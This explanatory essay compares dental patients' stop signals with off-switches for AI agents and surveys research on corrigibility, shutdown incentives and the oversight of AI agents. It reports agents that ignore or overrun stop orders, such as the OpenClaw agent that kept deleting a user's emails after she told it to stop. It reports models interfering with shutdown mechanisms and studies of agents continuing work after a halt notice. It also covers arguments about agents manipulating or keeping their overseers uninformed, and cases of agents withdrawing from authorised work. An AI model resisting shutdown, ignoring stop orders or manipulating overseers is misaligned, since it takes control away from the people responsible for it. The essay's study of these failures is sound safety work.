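Grasp is a soft, bean-shaped device that a patient squeezes to show how uncomfortable she is. A light squeeze produces small waves on a tablet screen and a slow, calm melody. A harder squeeze makes the waves bigger and the music faster and more intense. The hardest squeeze turns the waves red and sounds an alarm to signal that the patient needs a pause. Unlike a raised hand, the device lets her report discomfort before it is bad enough to stop for.

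*Use of a handheld communication tool for children and youths* (Rotevatn, Paz and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the handheld device Grasp with 121 patients aged 6 to 25 at two Norwegian dental clinics. Most were having surgery, an extraction or a filling. The 60 patients in the control group had standard care, in which they could talk or raise a hand. The other 61 (60 according to the abstract) could do the same and also had Grasp. The study therefore tests whether the device adds anything to ordinary signals, and can't show whether a stop signal is better than none.

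Staff set the squeeze levels to suit each patient, who then practised with the device. The researchers told dentists to adjust the treatment when they noticed discomfort and to pause if they heard the alarm. Before and after treatment, patients rated from 1 to 10 how easy it was to speak up, how confident they were that the dentist understood when they wanted to stop, and how confident they were that the dentist understood how they felt.

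After adjusting for age, sex and the scores beforehand, Rotevatn and colleagues report that Grasp raised the three scores by 2.54, 2.10 and 2.14 points. These figures are easy to misread. In the statistical model, the benefit depends on how confident the patient was to begin with. For speaking up, the estimate is

gain = 2.54 − 0.27 × score before treatment

The 2.54 is therefore the gain for a patient who started at 0, which is below the scale's minimum of 1. The table gives the model's implied gains for patients who started at 5 and 8, next to the unadjusted difference between the groups.

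| Question | Unadjusted difference | Gain if the score before was 5 | Gain if the score before was 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of speaking up | 0.61 (p = 0.02) | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Dentist understood when to stop | 0.38 (p = 0.11) | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Dentist understood how the patient felt | 0.43 (p = 0.09) | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The typical patient started between 6 and 8, so for most people the benefit was probably less than a point. Patients who had little confidence beforehand benefited more. This pattern was statistically significant for the first two questions but not quite for the third (p = 0.06). Part of it may come from the scale, since a patient who starts at 9 can gain only one point. Even without Grasp, the median score for whether the dentist understood when to stop was 10 out of 10 after treatment.

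Without the adjustment, the groups differed significantly only on ease of speaking up. At the university clinic, where the average age was almost 21, Grasp users scored higher than controls on speaking up and on stopping. At the municipal clinic, where the average age was 12.5, the groups did not differ significantly on any question. The controls there started with somewhat higher scores, which could have hidden a benefit, but the evidence is still weaker for children than for young adults.

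At each clinic, the researchers enrolled all the controls before anyone used Grasp, so that experience with the device wouldn't change how the dentists treated them. But anything else that improved over those months would also look like an effect of Grasp. The same eight dentists treated both groups and knew the study was about communication, so they may have become more attentive as it went on. Patients may also have given higher scores because the device was new.

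### Feeling in control and being in control

A patient's confidence that her dentist would stop can be mistaken. Rotevatn and colleagues measured patients' impressions, but they don't report how often patients set off the alarm or whether the dentists then stopped. The device recorded the strength of the squeeze five times a second, so another study could compare when each alarm went off with when the drill stopped.

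Earlier trials also measured how patients felt. *A videotaped intervention to enhance child control and reduce anxiety*, by Weinstein, Raadal and colleagues, studied 101 children aged 7 to 9, some of whom watched a two-minute video that proposed raising a hand to signal the dentist. Fear fell only in that group, and the more fearful children benefited more, which resembles the pattern with Grasp. *Evaluation of the effectiveness of a mobile application* (Nalci, Alaçam and Altunkaynak, 2022), a randomised trial with 46 root-canal patients, found lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol in the saliva of patients who used a communication app. Cortisol is better evidence of reduced stress than a questionnaire, but the control group had no app at all, so having something to do may have helped as much as a sense of control.

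Among the 105 children who signed an agreement with their dentist, the average worry score fell from 4.9 to 2.1 out of 10 over the course of treatment. There was no control group, and the children also had coping plans, rewards and in some cases sedation. A larger randomised trial in Britain has compared the same programme with usual care. Its entry in a clinical trials registry, ISRCTN's *Can we use a guided self-help cognitive behavioural therapy intervention* (2021), lists 467 children and a completion date of February 2026, but had no results when last updated in March. The trial's main outcome is anxiety after 12 months, so it too may reveal little about whether dentists stop when a child signals.

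Dental Protection's *Stress. How you can overcome it* (2014) reports that stop signals reduce anxiety even in patients who never use them. Hirst noticed that his patients looked more relaxed in the first three days after he installed the Dental Button, although nobody pressed it. They held it loosely, without a thumb over the switch. If patients relax because they believe the button works, a disconnected button would relax them just as well until somebody pressed it. A patient's calm is therefore poor evidence that a stop signal works, as is an overseer's feeling of reassurance about the stop button on her AI agent.

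Patients also often make the opposite mistake of overlooking a power to refuse that they already have. One person told Dental Fear Central that they and another person had never considered that they could walk out of a dental appointment. The two became willing to go only after learning that they could leave.

Some patients have reason to doubt the signal. Jerry Gordon, a dentist, writes that patients have told him of dentists who kept working after the patients had repeatedly raised their hands. He advises patients to test a new dentist by giving the signal when nothing hurts. Dental Fear Central adds that patients whose signal has been ignored may prefer a different one, such as slowly raising a leg. Similarly, a trainer might start again with a chin rest if a handler has ignored a dog's signal of stepping off the mat.

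Testing the signal lets the patient practice it and see whether the dentist stops, but one test doesn't prove much. A dentist who ignores one signal in five would still pass a single test 80% of the time. The patient will also probably test it when stopping is easy, and a dentist who stops willingly while polishing a tooth may be slower to stop in the middle of an extraction.

A written agreement can fail too. Kettle, Porritt and colleagues (2025), in *Your Teeth, You Are in Control*, interviewed 37 patients, parents and dental staff from the British trial. One parent recalled staff asking her daughter at every stage whether she was happy to carry on, but another said the dentist had read and signed her child's form only towards the end of the appointment, too late to do much good.

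### When stopping does harm

A patient on Dental Fear Central's message board worried that the Dental Button might make the drill slip and damage a tooth. Hirst replied that cutting the power without warning causes no problem, and that the danger would be a drill that started without warning. Another dentist, Gordon Laurie, couldn't think of any dangerous circumstances, but supposed that a stop at exactly the wrong point might spoil the preparation of a tooth for a crown. These are only two opinions, but they suggest that a sudden pause in drilling is more likely to affect the quality of the work than to injure the patient.

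If a patient wants to end the treatment rather than pause it, and the dentist has already opened a tooth, he may need to put in a temporary filling before she goes home. A raised hand could mean that she wants to rest or that she wants to leave. The dentist can usually take the drill out of her mouth, ask which she wants, and explain what would happen if they left the tooth as it was.

Professional advice differs on how much delay is acceptable. DDU's *Adults withholding consent*, written for dentists by an organisation that advises them on legal claims, tells them to comply immediately with a request to stop. If the patient's capacity to decide is impaired at that moment, the dentist must instead weigh the harm of stopping against the risk of continuing. Medical Protection's *Withdrawing consent*, which covers medicine in general, tells doctors to stop "as soon as it is safe to do so". It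 applies the same rule to patients who lack capacity and want to stop because of pain or discomfort.

Both rules leave an important judgement to the person who wants to finish the job. A dentist could decide that a panicking patient has lost the capacity to refuse, or that it won't be safe to stop at any point in the next ten minutes. The patient can't easily dispute either claim with instruments in her mouth.

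*Your Teeth You Are in Control* (2019), a Sheffield Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust leaflet that includes a form for the child to sign, warns that a dentist at a key point may need to finish before stopping. The child and dentist agree before treatment that, if this happens, the dentist will say roughly how much longer he needs. While she waits, the child can use one of the coping methods on the form, such as slow breathing or doing sums in her head.

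The time estimate is the most useful part of this arrangement. Even a patient who can't tell whether the dentist has reached a key point will notice if 20 seconds turn into three minutes. An overseer would have the same advantage if her AI agent asked for a short delay to finish moving some records. The estimate also shows the patient that the dentist has noticed her signal. If he carried on in silence, she might conclude that signalling was useless.

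The leaflet doesn't say what counts as a key point, set a maximum delay or limit how often the dentist may ask for more time. A stricter agreement could name the steps that the dentist can't interrupt and set a time limit for each. The dentist would have to stop when that time ran out, even if the patient didn't signal again.

The dentist could also ask for the patient's agreement just before he begins a step that he can't safely interrupt. Trainers who use the Bucket Game avoid procedures that nobody can interrupt, because a dog can't understand a warning that its signal won't work for the next minute. A dental patient can understand that warning and take her break first if she isn't ready.

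## The off-switch game: when an agent gains by letting a human stop it

Staying switched on helps an AI agent with almost any task. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." An agent therefore has a reason to stay on, unless it has a reason to let people stop it. That reason might be similar to a dentist's. A dentist who wants the treatment to go well for his patient watches for her raised hand because it tells him something he can't learn by looking at the tooth.

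In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an agent gains by deferring to a human. In their model, a robot is considering a single action whose value to a human may be positive or negative. The human knows the value but can't fully describe her preferences to the robot. The robot tries to do what is best for her but has only a rough idea of what that is. It moves first and has three options.

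1. It acts at once, bypassing the human, and she gets whatever the action is worth.

2. It switches itself off, which is worth 0.

3. It tells her what it would like to do and waits. She either lets it go ahead, so she gets the action's value, or switches it off, for 0.

Suppose the human always judges the action correctly. If the robot waits for her decision, she gets the full value of a good action and 0 instead of the loss from a bad one. If it acts at once, she gets the same gain but also the loss, and if it switches itself off, she gets neither. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is 99% sure that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

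The result depends on the human's choice carrying information about the action's value. If the off switch worked at random, waiting would sometimes block the action and sometimes allow it, regardless of its value, and the robot would do at least as well by picking the better of acting and switching off. The robot also has to be uncertain about the action's value. If it already knows the value, a human who always chooses correctly can't improve on its choice, and one who might make a mistake can only make things worse.

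In the off-switch game, the human always answers. But when the bookkeeper is in a meeting with her phone off, her agent learns nothing about the payments from her silence. If it treats that silence as approval, it loses the benefit of asking.

### How reliable the human has to be

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is unlikely to know when something is wrong.

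To model less extreme cases, they assume a human who makes more mistakes when little is at stake. With one setting of their formula, for example, she lets an action worth +10 go ahead 73% of the time and stops an action worth −20 about 88% of the time. Assuming that she errs less when more is at stake is generous, since an overseer may make her worst mistakes on the most important plans because those are the hardest to understand.

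*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption. When a person has only two options, any irrationality amounts to some chance of picking the worse one, so the paper models the human as a rational player whose preferences are sometimes reversed. The robot's best move then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average gain if good, its average loss if bad, and how often the human judges correctly in each case.

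Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the human judges rightly with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad, then

value of waiting = 7*q* − 6(1 − *q*) = 13*q* − 6

This is more than 1 if *q* exceeds 7/13, or about 0.54, so the robot should wait even for a human who does only slightly better than chance.

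If the robot is more confident and puts the probability of the good outcome at 0.95, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 10.5*q* − 1, so waiting is better only if *q* exceeds about 0.90. An agent that is more confident in its plan therefore needs a human with more reliable judgment before it gains by waiting for her.

The table gives the value of waiting for different overseers, including some who make one kind of mistake more than the other.

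| Overseer | Good actions she allows | Bad actions she stops | Value of waiting if the action is 70% likely to be good | Value of waiting if it is 95% likely to be good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| Right 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| Cautious | 60% | 100% | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 8.5 |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
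| *Acting without asking* | | | *1.0* | *8.5* |

An agent gains by waiting for an overseer when the harm she prevents outweighs the good she blocks. The less sure agent gains by waiting for any of the first three overseers, but the surer one gains only by waiting for the first. Neither gains from an overseer who approves everything, since the result is the same as not asking. An overseer who allows every good action and stops one bad action in ten is slightly better than no overseer for both agents (1.6 and 8.6).

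A small chance of disaster can restore an agent's reason to wait for a human's decision. If the bad outcome is worth −200 instead of −20, an agent that is 95% sure of success expects to lose 0.5 by acting, so it would do better to switch itself off. Waiting is better still if the human is right more than 51% of the time.

The agent makes this calculation with its own estimates, which may be wrong. If it is overconfident, it can lose its reason to defer when the overseer would be most useful. Suppose the action has a 70% chance of being good, the agent believes the chance is 95%, and the overseer is right 85% of the time. The agent calculates that waiting is worth 7.9 and acting 8.5, so it acts. At the true probability, waiting is worth 5.05 and acting is worth 1.

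The agent must also lose little by asking. With a perfect overseer, the less certain agent gains 6 by waiting, but the more certain one gains only 1, so it would act without waiting if the delay reduced its payoff by more than 1. And if the agent could learn what the human wants another way, it might do better to learn first and decide without her. Clark, whose argument about the human veto assumes an agent that is already sure of its goal, points out that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised this problem themselves.

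### When the agent knows more than the human

In the original game, the human knows exactly what the action is worth to her, but a real overseer usually doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the game so that the human and the agent each see only part of the situation. It keeps the human perfectly rational and gives both players the same payoff, so neither human error nor a conflict of interest can explain the results.

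If the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows, the agent can always defer to her without losing anything. But her veto is useful to the agent only while she knows something relevant that it doesn't, because otherwise it can do as well as possible without ever deferring. She may know better than the agent how she feels about the result, for example, just as a dog knows better than the vet how frightened it is, even though it doesn't know what a thermometer is for.

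Between these extremes, each side knows something the other doesn't. Garber and colleagues give the example of a person who asks an AI agent to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which of the two versions its code works on. The four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth in each, and not running it is worth 0.

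| | Code made for version 1.0 | Code made for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the agent always waits, she learns nothing about the code from its request. She refuses on version 1.0, where she expects to lose 1, and approves on version 2.0, where she expects to gain 2. The average payoff over all four cases is 1.

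The agent does better if it runs the older code without asking and asks only when it has the newer code. The human can then infer from the request that the agent has the newer code, and she approves it only on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to 1.75, but in one case out of four the agent runs code that she would have refused if she had known what it was.

The agent could avoid this by telling her which code it has. She would then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the agent could wait every time. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that can pass on everything it has observed never needs to bypass a rational human. They also construct games in which the agent can pass on only part of what it has observed, and giving it one more possible message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

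Giving the human more information can also make the agent defer less. In a variant of the example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose she can see only the first digit of the version number. She refuses if it is 1, because she expects to lose on average, and approves if it is 2. The agent then does best by always waiting, which gives an average payoff of 1.

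Now suppose she can see the full version number. She still refuses on version 1.0, but on version 1.1 she expects a small gain and approves. Those answers are right for code B, but wrong for code A, which works on 1.0 and fails on 1.1. The agent's best policy is therefore to run code A without asking and wait for her decision only with code B. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but she no longer gets to decide in half of all cases.

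Garber and colleagues argue that the human may have reason to object to a policy even if it gives her a higher payoff, because the payoff may not include everything she cares about, such as whether the agent asks her. They built these examples to prove that such cases exist and don't know how common they are in practice. They also found that a human who ignores what the agent's request reveals can do worse when she has more information, which may give the agent an incentive to keep her less informed.

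### Influencing whether people press the button

An agent that can affect what its overseer knows can also affect whether she tries to stop it. In Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023), the agent first makes a decision that may influence whether the human asks it to shut down, and later decides whether to obey. An agent could therefore obey every stop signal and still have influenced which signals the human sent.

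Nate Soares and three colleagues described this problem in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four requirements. The agent should

- tolerate or help with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
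- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

An agent that simply maximises a score will usually have a reason to influence whether people switch it off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent scores 100 for finishing its task and 0 for shutting down when someone presses the off button. The agent then gains by keeping people from pressing the button. If its designers raise the score for shutting down to 120, it gains by getting people to press the button. It has no reason to influence them either way only if the two scores are exactly equal.

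Soares and his colleagues tried to build an agent that was indifferent in this way. According to Clark, they proved that it would accept no loss, however small, to make sure that any agents it created would also shut down. In the example, if both scores are 100 and fixing a broken button lowers the score by 1, the agent leaves the button broken. Clark adds that their agent could have an incentive to cause its own shutdown.

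The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved a more general result, which Thorstad restates. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it expects to do better when nobody presses it, and will reliably press the button if it expects to do better when someone does. Most of the assumptions concern consistent preferences and planning ahead. One is that the agent has no objection to manipulating the button in itself.

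Thorstad thinks this leaves out the effect of being asked. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when he tells it to. A request to shut down could similarly change an agent's preferences in two ways. The request is evidence that continuing may do serious harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer not to defy one. He accepts that some agents may lack both motives, but argues that showing this takes separate evidence and that it doesn't follow from the theorem.

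### Why a goal of human welfare may not protect the veto

Clark's argument applies to agents that treat their goal as settled and so lack the first of these motives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such an agent's project would produce 100 units of whatever it aims at. There is a 5% chance that people will stop the project, which would lose 80 of those units. The expected loss is 0.05 × 80 = 4 units, and anything that makes people less likely to step in reduces it.

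The argument depends on several assumptions. The agent has consistent preferences and maximises the expected achievement of its goal. The goal takes time, and the agent has to keep running with that goal unchanged. Being stopped reduces how much of the goal is achieved on average. Most importantly, the agent does not expect human intervention to correct anything, either by showing that it has misunderstood the goal or by catching its mistakes in pursuing it.

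A goal of human welfare may not rule out manipulating the overseers, even if manipulation harms them. Clark points out that the people who hold the veto are a tiny part of the population whose welfare counts. He estimates that the leading AI laboratories and their regulators employ about 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people, or roughly 2.5 in a million. If the goal is to maximize everyone's total welfare and manipulation harms only the overseers, the harm can reduce that total by no more than about that share. Manipulation would then serve the goal whenever it added more welfare than the harm removed. In a town of 10,000 people with 200 overseers, the share is 2%.

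This calculation depends on a particular view of welfare. If living under accountable institutions is part of everyone's welfare, capturing the overseers harms the whole population, and it no longer matters that the overseers are a small fraction of it. The calculation also fails if the goal forbids manipulation outright. Clark acknowledges that his objection applies to few carefully developed theories of welfare. He is concerned that developers tend to train agents on measured welfare, and nobody measures whether people could still say no.

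Overseers may also have a good reason to use their veto less. Clark calls it trust when they can still see clearly what the agent is doing, could stop it, and choose not to. He calls it capture when the agent has reduced what they know or can do. An unused veto could therefore reflect either trust or capture.

Clark accepts that an agent behaves differently if it values correction. An agent can value correction even when it is sure of its goal, because it may expect to make mistakes that people would catch. In the example, if oversight reduces the project's value by 4 but prevents mistakes that would reduce it by 6, the agent loses 2 by removing oversight.

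This protection does not depend on the number of overseers, but it can weaken. As an agent becomes more competent, it expects people to catch fewer of its mistakes, just as the robot in the off-switch game gained less by waiting when it was more certain. The agent could also misjudge its own competence. If it underestimates people, it might overrule them, thinking it is helping them, when deferring would have served its own goal better.

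Clark conjectures that current training produces settled agents by default, but says the present evidence is against it. He also mentions AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's opposite view that agents trained to accept correction may tend to become easier to correct. Tests such as *ShutdownMod* (2026) examine what real agents do when an operator tells them to stop.

### An agent that doesn't mind how long it runs

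Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a way to keep agents from resisting shutdown that doesn't require them to be unsure of anything. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent would prefer some trajectories to others of the same length, but it would have no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

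Philosophers call preferences incomplete when a person can't rank two options but isn't indifferent between them either. Someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee will take the tea if it comes with a small bonus, but someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music will probably still be unable to rank them if the law firm offers a slightly better desk.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains why the agent needs a gap, which means having no preference between two results without being indifferent between them. When nobody presses the button, the agent should prefer a good result to a poor one, or it would be useless. But it shouldn't give anything up to swap either result for one in which someone presses the button, or the reverse. If it were indifferent between the button-pressed result and each of the other two, it would also have to be indifferent between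 the good result and the poor one. So it needs a gap between results with and without the button pressed.

For example, an agent starts paying invoices at 11:00, one a minute, and is equally likely to be shut down at 12:00 or 1:00. It could spend its first ten minutes making sure that it runs until 1:00.

| | Invoices paid if it shuts down at noon | Invoices paid if it shuts down at one | Average |
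|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 60 | 120 | 90 |
| Makes sure it runs until one | 50 | 110 | 110 |

An ordinary agent compares the averages and interferes, because interfering guarantees that it will run until one. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Leaving the button alone is better by ten invoices in both columns, so this agent has no reason to interfere. In his comments on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley expects this to be typical, because resisting shutdown nearly always uses time or energy that the agent could have spent on its task.

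The main objection is that the agent also ignores good reasons to keep running. It would have just as little reason to spend the same ten minutes charging the laptop it runs on, even if the battery would otherwise die at noon. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax and argues that it has no upper limit, since the benefit of running longer can be arbitrarily large. People could charge the laptop themselves, but only if they knew it needed charging.

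Thorstad's example comes from a 2026 study in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on a small grid. The agents learned to choose almost randomly between shorter and longer games and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. This made them almost perfectly useful by the researchers' measure, but an ordinary agent would often have chosen the longer game and collected more coins. The researchers acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

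A more technical objection is that incomplete preferences may not stay incomplete. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes an agent that makes people press the button in some situations and keeps them from pressing it in others, which improves the results without changing the overall chance of a press. The agent would have no preference about the button itself, yet people would no longer control it. Thornley replies that his agent already prefers not to resist, since resisting wastes resources, and that filling the gaps in its preferences wouldn't reverse a preference it already has. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* answers the related claim that agents with such gaps will choose plans that are worse by their own standards.

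Thornley's proposal removes a reason for the agent to resist shutdown, and this effect doesn't weaken as the agent becomes more confident. But the proposal gives the agent no reason to ask anyone before it acts. Uncertainty about what people want can provide that reason. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a safe agent needs both.

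## AI agents told to stop while working

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked an AI agent to look through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and take no action until she told it to. Yue was director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she worked on making AI systems do what people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model run commands on its owner's computer. It started deleting emails without asking her.

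Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. There she killed all the running processes, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

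TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails. Yue's posts give no number, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports only that the agent tried to delete emails.

### How the agent lost its instruction

A language model works from a text containing the conversation so far, including its instructions, the commands it has run and their results. It can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches the limit, the agent's software replaces older text with a shorter version, a step called compaction. If the shorter version leaves out an instruction, the model continues as if nobody had given it.

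Yue had used the same instruction for weeks on a small test inbox, and it had worked. She explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost the instruction. She wasn't sure this was the only cause, because before the incident she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files and thought she might have missed one.

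The user had told the agent to wait for her approval before acting, so her silence should have meant no. But the rule existed only in the text that the agent read, and once it was gone, her silence no longer stopped the agent. If the email account had blocked deletions until she confirmed them, the agent could have lost the rule without doing any damage.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in the company's own models, which were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training a model specifically to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer. Such training makes forgetting less likely, but an overseer still can't be sure that a model will follow an instruction given hours earlier.

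Compaction doesn't explain why the stop messages failed, because Yue sent them after the deletions had begun. Her version of OpenClaw probably treated them as ordinary conversation, leaving the model to decide what to do about them. The software already recognised certain phrases as orders to abort. According to its release notes, a test version numbered for the day after her post added "stop openclaw", allowed exclamation marks after a stop phrase, and made the exact words "do not do that" a stop trigger. The notes don't mention Yue, but two of her messages used those words.

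The new version still requires the stop phrase to be the whole message. "Stop don't do anything" isn't among the phrases the notes list, so the agent may treat a frightened user's full sentence as an ordinary request instead of the order she intended. Dental patients avoid this problem by agreeing on a signal beforehand and rehearsing it. An agent's owner could likewise test the stop phrase on a harmless task, preferably a long one in her real inbox, since the small test inbox had given Yue false confidence.

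Afterwards the agent apologised and told Yue that it had saved a hard rule in its memory to show her a plan and get explicit approval before acting. This may help, but the new rule is also text that the agent has to read and follow.

### Asking an agent to stay out

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) measured how often agents ignore people, using a notice called the Recuse Signal. The notice is a line of text in a fixed format that a computer shows to any program that connects to it. It can tell AI agents to stay out, go slowly or take note of a warning, and a later version can also tell an agent that is already working to halt. Agents can ignore the notice, just as search engines can ignore the file a website uses to ask them not to copy its pages.

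A notice to stay out is an objection posted in advance. It differs from a start signal because an agent that sees no notice goes ahead. The agent can comply with the notice easily because it hasn't begun the work yet.

In the first experiment, agents had to log in to a server and check how much disk space was free. The task was harmless and their passwords worked, so the notice was their only reason to stop. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, withdrew in all five of their runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, withdrew in both of its runs. When Munirathinam hid the notice from the OpenAI models, they completed the task every time.

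Munirathinam then added a line to the instructions saying that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o went ahead in four runs out of five, while the other two agents still withdrew every time. Claude Code reasoned that the server's notice carried more authority than a claim in its instructions. That reasoning makes it harder to trick with a false authorisation, but would also make it withdraw when the authorisation was real.

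A larger experiment gave five models 20 runs each. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew every time. GPT-4o withdrew in 75% of runs and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 55%. Llama-3.3-70B registered the notice in only three runs and withdrew in none of them. In most of its other runs it produced garbled output and never connected, so Munirathinam doesn't count it as defiant.

The agents could tell the notices apart. None withdrew in the 176 runs where the notice was only a request to go slowly or take note. But they didn't measurably slow down, and no agent told its user about a warning.

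### Telling an agent to halt

Munirathinam's next experiment used a task with several steps, so that some work would remain when the order to halt arrived. The agent had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, then write a summary. After its first or second command, it received a notice to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator.

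In half of the 40 runs, the notice appeared at the end of a command's output, where a server could put it. In the other half, the same words appeared as a message in the conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each did 20 runs, and neither model stopped in any of them. On average, they ran about two and a half more commands after the notice, which was roughly the rest of the task.

The placement of the stop notice affected only whether the agents noticed it. They never mentioned it when it came with the output of a command, but mentioned it in all 20 runs when it came through the conversation. In those runs, the agent typically finished the checks, wrote its summary and then noted, sometimes apologetically, that someone had asked it to stop.

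Munirathinam repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using only notices in the command output. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 runs and mentioned the notice in 19. GPT-4o-mini, retested for comparison, still never stopped. The table shows these results beside those for the notice to stay out.

| Model | Withdrew when asked to stay out | Stopped when told to halt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
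| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested on this task |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 of the 3 runs in which it registered the notice | Not tested on this task |

Three models were tested both on staying out of areas closed to them and on stopping work when told to. GPT-4o-mini always stayed out but never stopped. Gemini was the only one that ever stopped, but it was the worst at staying out. A company that tests whether an agent obeys access restrictions therefore can't assume that the agent will also stop work when told to.

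Munirathinam explains this behavior as a drive to finish a task already under way. The paper also acknowledges a milder reading. The remaining commands only read information, so an agent that ran two more and then reported the halt may have been wrapping up. Either way, the agent broke the Recuse rules, which allow it to complete only the smallest step needed to leave things safe, but an overseer would worry much less about an agent that was wrapping up. A test in which the remaining commands deleted something would help to distinguish the two explanations.

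The agents may also have had a good reason to ignore text in a command's output. Attackers hide instructions in web pages and files to hijack AI agents, and Munirathinam accepts that a malicious server could misuse the Recuse Signal in the same way. But this can't fully excuse the agents that ignored the notice when it came through the conversation, where they normally receive instructions.

Munirathinam also summarises other studies in which models handled interruptions badly. Schlatter and colleagues warned models during a task that their environment would shut down before they could finish. In more than 100,000 runs, several models interfered with the shutdown mechanism, in one case 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction to allow it. This is worse than continuing after being told to stop, because a model that disables the mechanism also defeats the next attempt to stop it. Zou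 and colleagues studied agents doing long tasks on websites while users added, revised or withdrew requests. Even strong models handled these changes poorly.

All these halt rates should be treated with caution. Each OpenAI model had only ten runs per method of delivering the notice, and Gemini's 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 56 to 94%. The tests used one short task on one server. Developers have released several newer generations of models since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so an overseer can't use these rates to predict how often her current agent would stop. The tests do show that an agent can read an order to stop, mention it and finish the job anyway.

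### Stopping an agent from outside

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that carries out the model's commands and gives it the results. Munirathinam changed this program to search every result for the halt notice and to end the run as soon as the notice appeared, without giving the model another turn.

This enforced stop worked in all 120 runs, 20 for each of six models, and caused no false stops in 60 runs without a notice. The perfect score follows from the design, since a model that gets no further turn can't issue another command. The experiment also showed that the program could handle the different ways the six models send commands, including several at once.

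Without the enforced stop, the same six models stopped in only 28 of 120 runs of the same simulated task. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, while the other five models stopped in eight of their 100. Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model in the study, stopped in at most five of its 20 runs. Together, the six models carried out 195 further actions that the enforced stop would have prevented.

An enforced stop has to end everything the agent has started. If a model starts a program that deletes emails one after another, and its owner cuts off only the model, the deletions continue. The comment about looping in Yue's screenshot suggests that her agent may have been doing something like this, and she was right to kill all the processes on the computer.

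Searching the results for a halt notice also lets anyone who can put text in front of the agent stop it. With this version of the stop on Yue's computer, a stranger could have halted her agent by emailing her the notice. An unwanted halt usually does less harm than a missed one, but a separate stop button that only Yue could press would avoid the problem.

A sudden stop can also leave work in a dangerous state, for example halfway through moving money between accounts. Similarly, a dentist can't always stop at once after opening a tooth. Munirathinam suggests first asking the agent to stop, which gives it a chance to tidy up and explain itself, and relying on an enforced stop if it doesn't respond. The enforced stop takes away the agent's next turn.

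### When a search tool declines to answer

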